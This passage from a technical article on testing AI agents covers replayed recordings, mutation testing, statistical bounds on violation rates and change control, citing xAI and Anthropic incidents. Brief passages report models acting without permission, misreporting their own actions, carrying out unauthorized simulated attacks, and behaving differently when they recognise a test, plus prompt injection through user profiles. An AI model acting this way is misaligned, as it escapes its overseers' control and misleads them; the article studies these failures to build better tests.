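Chawla and Koul used a design they call full-stub as a baseline. It replaces every step, including the tool, with its recording. A stub is a stand-in that returns a fixed result. The stub for `place_order` always returns the recorded sale of 1,000 shares, so the test gives the same verdict whatever the tool's code contains.

| Code of `place_order` | Every step recorded | Tool runs live |
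|---|---|---|
| Without the guard | fails | fails |
| With the guard | fails | passes |
| With the guard and a harmless edit | fails | passes |

A developer can't make the full-stub test pass by fixing the tool, and may be tempted to change the stored result to "blocked" instead. The test would then always pass, even after someone removed the guard.

### Results on six incidents

The benchmark contains six small incidents: the trade, a refund whose amount equals the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email sent to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and a deleted production file. Each agent calls a model, then a tool, then the model again.

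The cut-point tests failed on the unguarded code and passed on the guarded code in all six cases. They also passed after 30 harmless rewordings. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and assertions together, and acknowledge that the results show only that the mechanism works on these cases.

They then used mutation testing, which measures how well tests detect faults. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small deliberate fault, such as `<` in place of `>`. Each copy is called a mutant, and a test kills it by giving a different verdict on it than on the correct code. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues report in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) that more than 24,000 developers at Google have used the method. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found strong evidence that tests able to detect mutants also detect real faults.

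Of 192 mutants of the six guarded tools, the cut-point tests killed 51 and the full-stub tests killed none. The full-stub tests could not have killed any, because they never run the tools. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary test that calls `place_order` directly with a quantity of 1,000. The written version of Chawla and Koul's talk includes a test much like this, and this kind of test would probably kill about as many mutants as the cut-point tests did. Chronicle's advantage should be greater when a long series of steps leads up to the bad call, but the benchmark has no loops, retries or routing between agents.

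### The surviving mutants

The other 141 mutants survived for two reasons:

```
192 mutants
     51  killed
    110  survived: same behaviour on the recorded input
     31  survived: changed only output that the assertion ignores

share killed among mutants that changed behaviour on the recorded input:
     51 / (51 + 31) = 51 / 82 = 62%
```

Suppose the refund agent once paid $5,512 on order 5512, and the shop then added a guard that refuses refunds above $2,000. A test that replays this incident would treat the following mutants differently:

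| Guard refuses if | The $5,512 refund | Mutant | Effect on other refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount < 2000` | goes out | killed | The shop can't refund $140 |
| `amount > 2001` | refused | survives | $2,000.50 goes out |
| `amount != 2000` | refused | survives | The shop can't refund $140 |
| `amount > 2000`, but with a different status label | refused | survives | None on payments |

Chawla and Koul correctly point out that none of the surviving mutants lets the recorded unsafe action through. But the 62% figure excludes the 110 mutants, some of which could still do harm on other inputs, as two rows of the table illustrate. The tests killed 27% of all the mutants.

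Adding ordinary cases beside the recording fixes this. One test checks that a $140 refund goes out, which kills the `!=` mutant, and another checks that a $2,000.01 refund does not, which kills the mutant with the limit of 2001.

Ignoring the status label is reasonable as long as nothing depends on it. If the model reads the label when writing to the customer, a wrong label could produce a wrong message, so the shop would need a test for the label.

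### Mocks that replace too much

The full-stub baseline is an extreme case of a common problem with mocks, which developers often use to replace parts of a program. Hora and Robbes (2026) point out in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that a test using a mock is reliable only if the mock behaves like the real code, which it may stop doing as the code changes.

They studied over 1.2 million changes made in 2025 to 2,168 software projects. Among changes that touched tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They counted mocks mainly by looking for names such as "mock" and "stub", and didn't measure whether the resulting tests missed more faults. Still, a team that lets a coding agent write its invariant tests should check what the mocks replace. This test, for example, looks sensible:

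```
runtime.needs_approval = Mock(return_value=True)

run = start(agent, scripted_model)       # proposes a refund of $140
assert run.waiting_for_approval
assert payments == []
```

A test that mocks the function containing the approval threshold would pass even if someone had raised the real threshold to $1,000. The refund agent's tests should replace the model and the payment service but run the shop's real code for everything between the proposal and the payment.

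A recording has one advantage over a handwritten mock, which is that it matched the real system at least once.

### Showing that a test can fail

A test that has always passed may be unable to fail. The team can check by removing the guard, as in the refund agent's list of deliberate faults. If the test still passes, it doesn't test the guard.

In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) tested a program that checks evidence for claims about AI agents. The program had 112 statements that reject bad evidence. Hill deleted them one at a time, and for 75 of them every test still passed. A set of sixteen falsified examples, made to show that the program could reject bad evidence, caught only ten of the deletions.

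Hill also compared two ways of improving the tests. Fixing four known defects and testing those fixes added seven refusal statements, but the tests still caught only 37 deletions among the original 112. Writing a test for each refusal that had survived deletion raised the total to 112 out of 119. Hill measured only one program, Hill's own, and the second method was almost bound to raise this score. But the first result suggests that a team that adds tests only after incidents may leave guards untested until they fail.

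The measurement can also go wrong. Hill's tools reported success seven times without measuring anything, including one perfect score. If the tests crash on every mutant, a carelessly written script counts every mutant as killed. The unchanged code should therefore pass the tests before the mutation run starts.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example of removing a guard. In its simulation, a robot's actions pass through a layer of checks, one of which holds risky actions until a person approves them. In the approval test, the layer blocked every unapproved request with this check and none without it.

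On a broader set of unauthorized actions, removing the approval check lowered the share blocked only from 97.2% to 79.3%, because other checks still blocked most of them. Removing the component that monitors the robot during an action left the share at 97.2%, but the system then detected no violations during execution. Each guard therefore needs its own test, since a suite that measured only blocked requests would not reveal that the monitoring component was missing.

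The drop from all to none was also certain in advance, since Qin and colleagues had programmed only one component to check for approval. They generated the approvals at random, so the experiment gives no evidence about how well people would decide. It does show that the test responds to the guard, which is the purpose of removing it.

Faults in an agent's behaviour can serve as mutants too. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), the tests for the first versions of several agents caught 86% to 100% of such faults. The two they missed were making up numbers and skipping a required lookup.

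### Tests that pass because nothing happened

A test can pass simply because nothing happened, as when Deng and colleagues' idle agent prevented every denied effect. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software. GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that processes emails, asserting that it returned zero, made no calls and left both messages in place. The tests still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`. Better tests required the function to mark messages as read or delete them, so a function that did nothing would fail.

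Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Doc2Harness* with positive controls, extra checks that the test could have observed a violation. They asked 19 models to write runtimes for coding agents and tested those runtimes with a scripted model. In one test, the scripted model tries to read a file outside the permitted folder through a link, and the file's contents must not appear. A runtime with a broken reading tool would pass, so a control could first read a permitted file and check that its contents appear. If a control fails, Ge and colleagues count the test as failed.

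The approved payment in the refund agent's paired runs is already a control of this kind. Runtimes written by models need such tests, because even those from GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the comparison, passed only 53% of 328 cases.

### When recordings go stale

Chronicle detects some changes that make a recording outdated. If the new code calls a recorded model three times and the recording contains only two calls, the replay stops with an error, and the team has to record the run again.

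This check counts the crossings of each boundary but ignores their order. Suppose an edit makes the refund agent pay before it asks for approval. If the test replays both steps from the recording, each still happens once, so the replay raises no error. Chawla and Koul suggest also checking the order, but the tested version doesn't. Applying the refund agent's approval condition to the replayed trace would also catch the mistake.

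A changed prompt is harder to handle because the replay still runs if the number of calls is the same, even though the recorded reply answers the old prompt. The test is still valid for the guard, which has to refuse a $5,512 refund whatever the prompt. But it can't show whether the model still proposes such refunds under the new prompt.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the opposite arrangement for this case. The new model or prompt runs live with the recorded tool results, and the test compares its conclusions with the old ones. This works only if the model looks up the same information as before. If it looks up a different order, the recording has no result for it, and a fake shop would be more useful.

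Chronicle can't yet record tool calls that run in parallel or replay an error that a recorded step raised. The refund agent therefore still needs scripted tests for two refunds in one turn and for a payment service that fails.

It's also unclear how well the method works with real models. Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions, but every model in the benchmark was a fixed function. The only real model, a small one running on a laptop, was used to measure the overhead of recording.

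### Personal data in recordings

A recording of the kettle incident contains the customer's message and order, and perhaps a name and address. If the team stores it with the code, every developer can read it, and it stays in the project's history even after someone deletes the file. Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it saves anything. Temporal advises teams to scrub personal data from workflow histories used in tests, or not to test this way.

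Removing data from a recording can stop it from reproducing the incident. In the payout case, the guard compares the requested account with the correct one. If both account numbers become "REDACTED", they match, and the guard lets the payout through. Replacing each number with a different made-up one keeps the mismatch. The team should then run the edited recording against both versions of the tool to confirm that the test still fails without the guard and passes with it.

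## Tests with the live model: AgentAssay and the number of runs needed

Testing whether the model makes mistakes more often after a change to the prompt or the model version requires live runs rather than replayed recordings. Measuring the rate of mistakes takes far more runs than the suite's single pass through 20 complaints.

### What to count

For the refund agent, live runs could answer these questions about a new version:

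| Question | Situation | Runs that count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Does it propose forbidden actions more often? | The supervisor has rejected a refund, and the customer keeps insisting | The model proposes the refund again, whole or in parts |
| Does it ask for approval when it should? | A customer wants $60 back, which the gate lets through, but the story doesn't match the order | The model proposes the refund without asking the supervisor |
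| Does it abandon approved work? | The supervisor approves $140, and the customer then changes the subject | The refund never goes out |

When the model proposes a rejected refund again, the runtime should block it, so no invariant breaks. The test still has to count the `propose` lines in the trace as well as the effects, because repeated proposals waste steps, and a model that makes them in 5% of runs instead of 0.1% will reach any gap in the gate fifty times as often.

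### How much a clean series proves

Suppose the model never repeats a rejected refund in n runs. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean series is (1 - p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05      so      p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

n = 100:   p = 1 - 0.05^0.01 = 0.0295, about 3%
```

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same result. At the cost and speed estimated for the suite's live runs, the bounds take this much:

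| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the rate | Model charges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | $0.62 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | $3.10 | 24 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | $9.30 | 73 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $93 | 12 hours |

Completing all 20 complaints without a violation doesn't rule out a violation rate of one run in eight. The 300 respected rejections in Deng and colleagues' tests give an upper bound on that rate of 1% for the three models together, or 3% for each model alone.

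### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, builds a test tool around such calculations. *AgentAssay* is a technical report by a single author, who also wrote the tool. The tool runs the agent repeatedly, computes a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate and compares it with a threshold:

```
pass            the whole interval is at or above the threshold
fail            the whole interval is below the threshold
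inconclusive    the threshold lies inside the interval
```

Suppose the shop wants the model to ask about suspicious refunds at least 85% of the time, and in the test it asks in 90% of runs. The verdict depends on the number of runs:

| Runs | Model asked | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

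Red Hat's rule of seven right choices out of eight would accept an agent whose confidence interval for the rate of right choices runs from 53% to 98%. For release decisions, AgentAssay lets a change through if it passes, blocks it if it fails, and refers it to a person if the result is inconclusive.

The tool uses the Wilson interval, a standard approximation for rates. For 100 runs without a violation, it puts the violation rate between 0% and 3.7%. The upper limit is above 3% mainly because a two-sided interval splits its 5% error between both ends, which leaves 2.5% for the upper one. The exact formula with 0.025 in place of 0.05 gives 3.6%, and the approximation accounts for the remaining difference. A team that only wants to know how high the violation rate could be can use the one-sided bound of 3%, as long as it chooses the method before seeing the results.

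These verdicts don't suit an invariant. If the threshold is 100%, the lower end of the interval is always below it, so no number of clean runs is enough to pass. Even a threshold of 99% requires 381 runs without a failure. The intervals should therefore apply only to the model's choices.

### Comparing the old version with the new

AgentAssay can also compare the pass rates of two versions. It reports a regression if the p-value is below 5% and the drop reaches a minimum size, such as 10 percentage points. The p-value is the chance of a drop at least this large if the new version is really no worse. The minimum size prevents a very large test from reporting a trivial difference as a regression.

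For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real drop, the number of runs per version is:

```
n = (1.645 + 1.282)^2 × [old × (1 - old) + new × (1 - new)] / (old - new)^2

from 90% to 80%:   n = 8.57 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 215, rounded up
```

The team can reuse its results for the old version, so each change needs only 215 new runs, which cost about $6.70 for the refund agent. Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes many more runs. For example, the team needs roughly 1,150 runs of each version to notice that the model now repeats rejected refunds in 1% of runs instead of 0.1%.

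Bhardwaj's figures need checking before anyone uses them to plan a test. One worked example gives 109 runs for a test against a fixed threshold, but the formula it cites gives 190. The claim that AgentAssay misses at most 10% of drops of the minimum size is also flawed. If the minimum is 10 points and the pass rate has fallen by exactly 10, the measured drop is below 10 about half the time, and the tool then reports no regression, however many runs the team does. Setting the minimum well below the drop the team wants to catch, for example at 5 points to catch a drop of 10, avoids this.

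Testing many situations at once also produces false alarms. With 20 situations and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 - 0.95^20, or 64%. AgentAssay applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. This keeps the overall risk at 5%, but detecting the same drop in each situation then takes more runs.

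All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Bhardwaj warns that a provider may answer identical requests from a cache, in which case 100 runs contain much less information than they seem to. The provider may also update the model during the test.

### Stopping early

A sequential test checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is clear enough. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The team picks a violation rate it would accept and one it would not, for example 0.1% and 3%, and an error rate of 5% for each mistake. The test then keeps a running score of how much better the results fit the bad rate than the good one:

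```
clean run     adds  ln(0.97 / 0.999)  =  -0.0295
violation     adds  ln(0.03 / 0.001)  =  +3.40

accept when the score reaches  -ln(0.95 / 0.05)  =  -2.94
reject when the score reaches  +ln(0.95 / 0.05)  =  +2.94
```

If every run is clean, the score reaches -2.94 after 100 runs and the test accepts the model. If the first violation occurs on or before run 16, the test rejects the model at once. On run 16, the score would be 3.40 minus 15 times 0.0295, or 2.96. A first violation on run 17 would bring the score to 2.93, just short of the limit, so the test would continue. If no other violation followed, it would accept the model after 217 runs in total.

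A model with a true rate of 3% completes 100 runs cleanly 4.8% of the time, just under the 5% that the team allowed. But a model with a rate of 1% does so 37% of the time. Acceptance therefore means that the results fit a rate of 0.1% much better than 3%, not that the rate is 0.1%. After 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is still 3%.

Accepting a model after one violation in 217 runs is reasonable if the model only proposed the action and the runtime blocked it. If money went out without approval, the test should stop and fail, whatever the score.

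### The claims of 78% and 86%

Bhardwaj tried AgentAssay on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tasks in online shopping, customer support and programming. The 7,605 runs cost $227. One experiment compared several ways of checking for a regression:

| Method | New runs per check | Changes detected, according to Bhardwaj |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 0% |
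| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20 | 86% |
| All methods, with stored traces | 0 | 94% |

The claimed 78% saving comes from using 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents passed every run in this experiment, and a sequential test with no failures always stops after the same number of runs. For an agent with a true pass rate of 90%, tested against a threshold of 80%, the test would take a little over 50 runs on average. The saving holds for agents that almost never fail, but it is smaller for agents near the threshold, where a team most needs the answer.

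Bhardwaj defines a fingerprint as a list of 14 numbers that summarise a trace, such as the share of calls to each tool, the number of steps, the length of the output and the cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. This can reveal changes that pass rates miss, such as when a new model still resolves every complaint but calls the refund tool twice as often.

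The comparison of 86% with 0% doesn't show how well the fingerprints detect regressions. Every run passed, so the methods that reported no drop in the pass rate were right. Bhardwaj also describes no deliberate fault in the agents, and without a known change nobody can tell how many of the differences the fingerprints registered were false alarms. A proper experiment would break the agent on purpose and also compare an unchanged agent with itself. Bhardwaj writes that tests with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

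The 100% saving in the last row of the table is harder to accept. Bhardwaj attributes it to the tool reading only stored traces, but also concludes that finding a regression in a new version requires new runs of that version. The total number of runs is also unexplained. The experiment had 250 checks with a fixed 100 runs each, which would make 25,000 runs, over three times that total.

The three verdicts and the sequential test use established statistics, so a team can adopt them without relying on these results. Fingerprints may help the team choose which traces to read after a change, but they would make a poor release gate because a fingerprint also changes when the model just writes shorter replies.

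### Why a low rate can't replace a check in code

Suppose the shop had put the approval rule only in the prompt, and 300 live runs produced no unapproved refund. The true rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, with 2,000 large refunds a month, the shop might pay 20 without approval. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost around $930 and take five days. It would also have to repeat the runs after every change to the model or the prompt, including changes a provider makes without notice.

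The bound also applies only to complaints like those in the test. Customers who want money they aren't owed can try one wording after another. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A gate in the runtime doesn't depend on the customer's wording. Its code can be faulty, as Agno's was, but a scripted test can reproduce the fault and confirm the repair in seconds, whereas testing a reworded prompt takes another long series of live runs.

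Even with an approval check, a low rate of improper refund proposals is useful. If a new route skips the check by mistake, the model will do less damage before someone notices.

### Rules that exist only in the model's behaviour

Code can't enforce everything the shop cares about. No simple function can decide whether a complaint is clear enough to act on, or whether a customer's story sounds wrong. A rule such as "ask when the request is ambiguous" exists only in the model's behaviour, so the best evidence is the measured rate at which the model follows it.

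The shop can at least reduce how much depends on the model. If a customer has three open orders and writes "my order arrived broken", the runtime can refuse any refund until the customer has confirmed an order number. The model still decides how to ask, but it can't refund the wrong order by guessing.

For the remaining judgments, the shop has to set a threshold based on how much harm a mistake would do. The test should also include clear requests, where an unnecessary question counts as a failure. Otherwise a model that asks about everything would get a perfect score.

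The limits of what code can enforce depend on the agent's tools. It is possible to list all the harmful effects of three refund tools, but not those of a coding agent that can run any command. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model's alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer.

Such behaviour got worse in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September 2026 the company shelved the planned October release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also reported its own actions less accurately, which is another reason to read effects from a log and not from the model's closing message.

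Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at persisting until a task was complete, but sometimes carried on without asking for permission. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with asking first. A team that tested only whether the refund agent finishes approved work could mistake a similar change for a pure improvement. The press accounts give no failure rates or numbers of runs, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

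Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how much a rate depends on the situations tested. OpenAI found that it stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulated networks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be true because ordinary coding work and a security test give a model very different opportunities to misbehave. For the refund agent, a low rate on past complaints is weak evidence of how it will respond to customers who set out to deceive it.

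### Models that recognise a test

A measured rate can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models detect tests, points out that a model may behave better because someone is checking, or worse because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues on this, and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal states of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing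 and 1 is perfect.

It's less clear how often this changes what a model does. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which proves that the problem is possible but not that it is common. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. None of this work concerns refund agents, so a shop can't use it to estimate how far its own results might be wrong.

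The live runs should resemble ordinary work, using the real prompt, past complaints with the personal details replaced, and order numbers and amounts that look like the shop's own. The model could recognise a test from a customer called "Test User" with order 12345.

The shop can also compare the test with production by counting refusals per thousand complaints in both, since its runtime already records every proposal it refuses. If the model repeats rejected refunds in 0.1% of test runs but in 2% of similar real cases, the test doesn't represent real use. The model may have recognised the test, or real customers may be more persistent than those in the test. In either case, the gate has stopped the payments, and the team can add the real cases to its live runs.

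## Change control: a prompt edit at xAI and a routing fault at Anthropic

A passing test suite protects customers only if the configuration that passed is the one that runs. In 2025, xAI and Anthropic each published an account of changes that harmed a live product. Someone at xAI had edited a prompt without review, while some of Anthropic's requests went to the wrong servers for weeks before the company found out why.

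### A prompt edit without review

On May 14, 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that answers posts on X began replying to unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

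The replies stopped within a few hours, and xAI explained them the next day. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't say who had made the edit or how it got past review. The person may have had direct access to the live prompt or permission to approve their own changes, and these problems would need different fixes. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February.

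None of the four invariants would have failed, because Grok only wrote text. A live test with harmless questions would probably have shown the strange replies, but a test triggered by submitting a change doesn't run when someone edits the prompt without submitting the edit. A production check works better here, with the runtime computing a fingerprint of its prompt and comparing it with the approved one. This would have caught the edit regardless of its content, unless the person who made it could also approve fingerprints.

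### Old instructions from another part of the code

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot restored deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. on July 7, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, which remove parts of a prompt to see which ones matter. It blamed three lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".

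A fingerprint of the prompt file might have missed this, because the update changed other code, but a fingerprint of the prompt the model receives would have changed. For Grok, the file and the received prompt are never quite the same, because xAI's public repository contains templates that code fills in.

Publishing the prompts didn't reveal the problem either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison points out that the line about political correctness doesn't appear in the history of xAI's public prompt repository. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommends updating it automatically with each release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) later credited xAI with regularly releasing its full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their main systems. But readers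 still can't confirm that a published prompt is the one running.

Some of Grok's later problems came from text outside its configuration. According to xAI's explanation in Willison (2025), Grok searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that in August 2026, users made Grok repeat threats against Elon Musk by writing them in their profiles. Reviewing changes can't prevent this, so the suite needs tests that put hostile text into the search results and profiles the agent reads.

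### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers configured for very long ones | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix from September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
| A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted the output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
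| A compiler fault could make the most probable token disappear | August 25 or 26 (the post-mortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from September 4 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

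Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users reported. The company attributes this to noisy evaluations and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a change made that day to how traffic was routed.

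A rough calculation shows how hard the routing fault was to see in a quality score. Suppose the right servers solve 90% of tasks and the wrong ones 70%. The number of runs per version needed to notice the drop, by the formula for comparing two versions, would be:

```
misrouted   overall pass rate                         runs needed
 0.8%       0.992 × 90% + 0.008 × 70%  =  89.84%      about 600,000
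16%         0.840 × 90% + 0.160 × 70%  =  86.80%      about 1,700
```

Checking a routing rule doesn't require such a sample. If the log contains each request's length and server, a program can check that every short request went to a server for short requests. The first misrouted request would have broken this rule. The refund agent's four invariants don't include it, and all four would have held, since a worse answer can still comply with every approval requirement and limit.

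The second fault sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to users who wrote in English. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The fault also caused syntax errors in code, so it may have produced malformed tool calls. A schema check would have blocked those, and a rise in blocked calls would have been a useful warning.

The history of the compiler fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that the most probable token sometimes vanished at temperature zero and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had repaired the cause. This exposed a second fault that the workaround had hidden. "The most probable token is always among the candidates" is a good invariant for this code, but the test would have to run on the right hardware. The faulty operation gave correct results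 on ordinary processors, and on Anthropic's chips it failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems and would run them continuously in production. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports.

### Claude Code in 2026

A second account from April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns changes that did go through the company's tests.

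On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits. Its tests had shown that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and made delays much shorter. Someone still has to decide whether a measured trade-off like this is acceptable, and the company misjudged what users wanted. It restored the old setting on April 7.

On March 26, a change was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an idle hour. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. The fault got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company needed more than a week to find the cause. A scripted model and a fake clock could reproduce the situation:

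```
run.turn("look up the order")
clock.advance(minutes=61)
run.turn("continue")                    # old reasoning may go, once
run.turn("continue")
assert run.last_request.contains(reasoning_from_previous_turn)
```

The test needs the third message because the first turn after the pause looks the same with and without the fault. Anthropic believes the fault also led users to complain that their usage limits ran out early, since each request lost the savings from cached text. In the refund agent, a similar fault would show up on the cost meter as a higher cost per complaint.

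On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, except when a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

Anthropic now promises to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly and separately for each model, along with ablations and better tools for reviewing prompt edits. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might lower the model's intelligence. InfoQ (2026) adds that internal staff had been using different builds from the public, a practice Anthropic intends to change. These measures address the reported failures, but the account gives no results yet.

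### From change request to rollback

Suppose a developer wants shorter replies from the refund agent and adds a word limit to its prompt. A controlled release could go like this:

1. The developer opens a change request that gives the reason for the edit, what might get worse and how to undo it.
2. The build system assembles the complete agent and computes the fingerprint of its configuration.
3. The build system runs the tests required for this kind of change and stores the results under that fingerprint.
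4. Someone other than the author reads the change and the results, then approves the fingerprint.
5. The release tool confirms that this exact fingerprint has both a pass and an approval, then gives the new version a small share of the complaints.
6. The team raises the share in stages, or restores the old version if something goes wrong.

The fingerprint covers everything that can change the agent's behaviour and that the shop controls:

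```
config = {
  "prompt":  sha256(finished_prompt(test_customer)),
  "model":   [version, provider, temperature, reasoning_effort],
  "tools":   [[fingerprint(t), t.strict] for t in tools],
  "rules":   [policy_version, "enforcing"],
  "routes":  routing_table,
  "limits":  {"money": 0.50, "steps": 20, "approval_above": 100},
  "code":    [code_version, library_versions]
}
fingerprint = sha256(sorted_json(config))
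```

The finished prompt contains the customer's name and the date, so the build system always fills in the same test customer and date. In production, the runtime periodically assembles the same test prompt and compares it with the build system's version. This check catches edits to the live prompt and most instructions that other code adds. Code that adds a line only for certain customers could still go undetected, so the shop needs at least one test customer for each route.

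If the developer edits one word after the tests, the fingerprint changes, and the release tool requires a new test run and approval. The runtime also writes the fingerprint into every trace, so when complaints rise, the team can compare them by version. This would help with a problem Anthropic had in August 2025, when it had trouble connecting user reports to particular changes.

Requiring a second person's approval is also a check on well-meant edits. Willison quotes a deleted post in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI described an employee who changed a prompt, trying to help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". But approval can't replace the tests, because the March 2026 fault passed several reviews.

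A staged release limits the harm from a bad change, but detecting a loss of quality takes time. If the shop gets 1,000 complaints a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, it needs more than four days to collect the 215 runs that would reveal a drop from 90% to 80%. The release should stop the first time an invariant is broken. Each stage should also last longer than the longest pause the agent has to handle. A refund may wait overnight for a supervisor, so a release that reaches every customer within an hour finishes before that situation can be tested.

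Rollback has to restore the whole configuration, since nobody has tested the old prompt with the new tools. It can also break requests in progress. If the new version added a currency field to `issue_refund`, the old schema rejects any open approval that contains it. The suite should therefore start a refund on the new version, roll back, approve the refund, and check that the shop either pays once or asks for approval again.

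### Other paths to production

A required check is a test that a change must pass before the release tool will accept it. It can't block a change that reaches production another way, as the xAI edit apparently did.

| Path | Protection |
|---|---|
| An admin page where staff can edit the live prompt | Staff can read it there but not edit it |
| A setting or switch outside the code | The fingerprint includes its value |
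| An update to code that other teams also use | The suite tests the assembled agent after every such update |
| The list of approved fingerprints | Only the release tool can write to it |
| An administrator who can turn off the required check | A second administrator has to agree, and the system alerts the team |
| A change at the model's provider | Scheduled runs |

The team can test these protections the same way as the guards in the code. In a copy of production, someone with an ordinary developer account tries to edit the prompt directly. If the edit succeeds, the runtime should at least detect the wrong fingerprint.

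The shop also has to decide what the runtime should do then. Stopping it completely would leave every customer without an answer. The runtime could instead block all payments, pass new complaints to staff and load the last approved configuration.

### Failed tests, emergencies and flaky tests

Sometimes a team has good reason to release a version despite a failed test. Perhaps one of the 20 old complaints now gets a clumsy but harmless reply, and the release repairs something more important. An override should apply only to that test and that configuration:

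```
test:       past_complaints, case 14
config:     9f3a...
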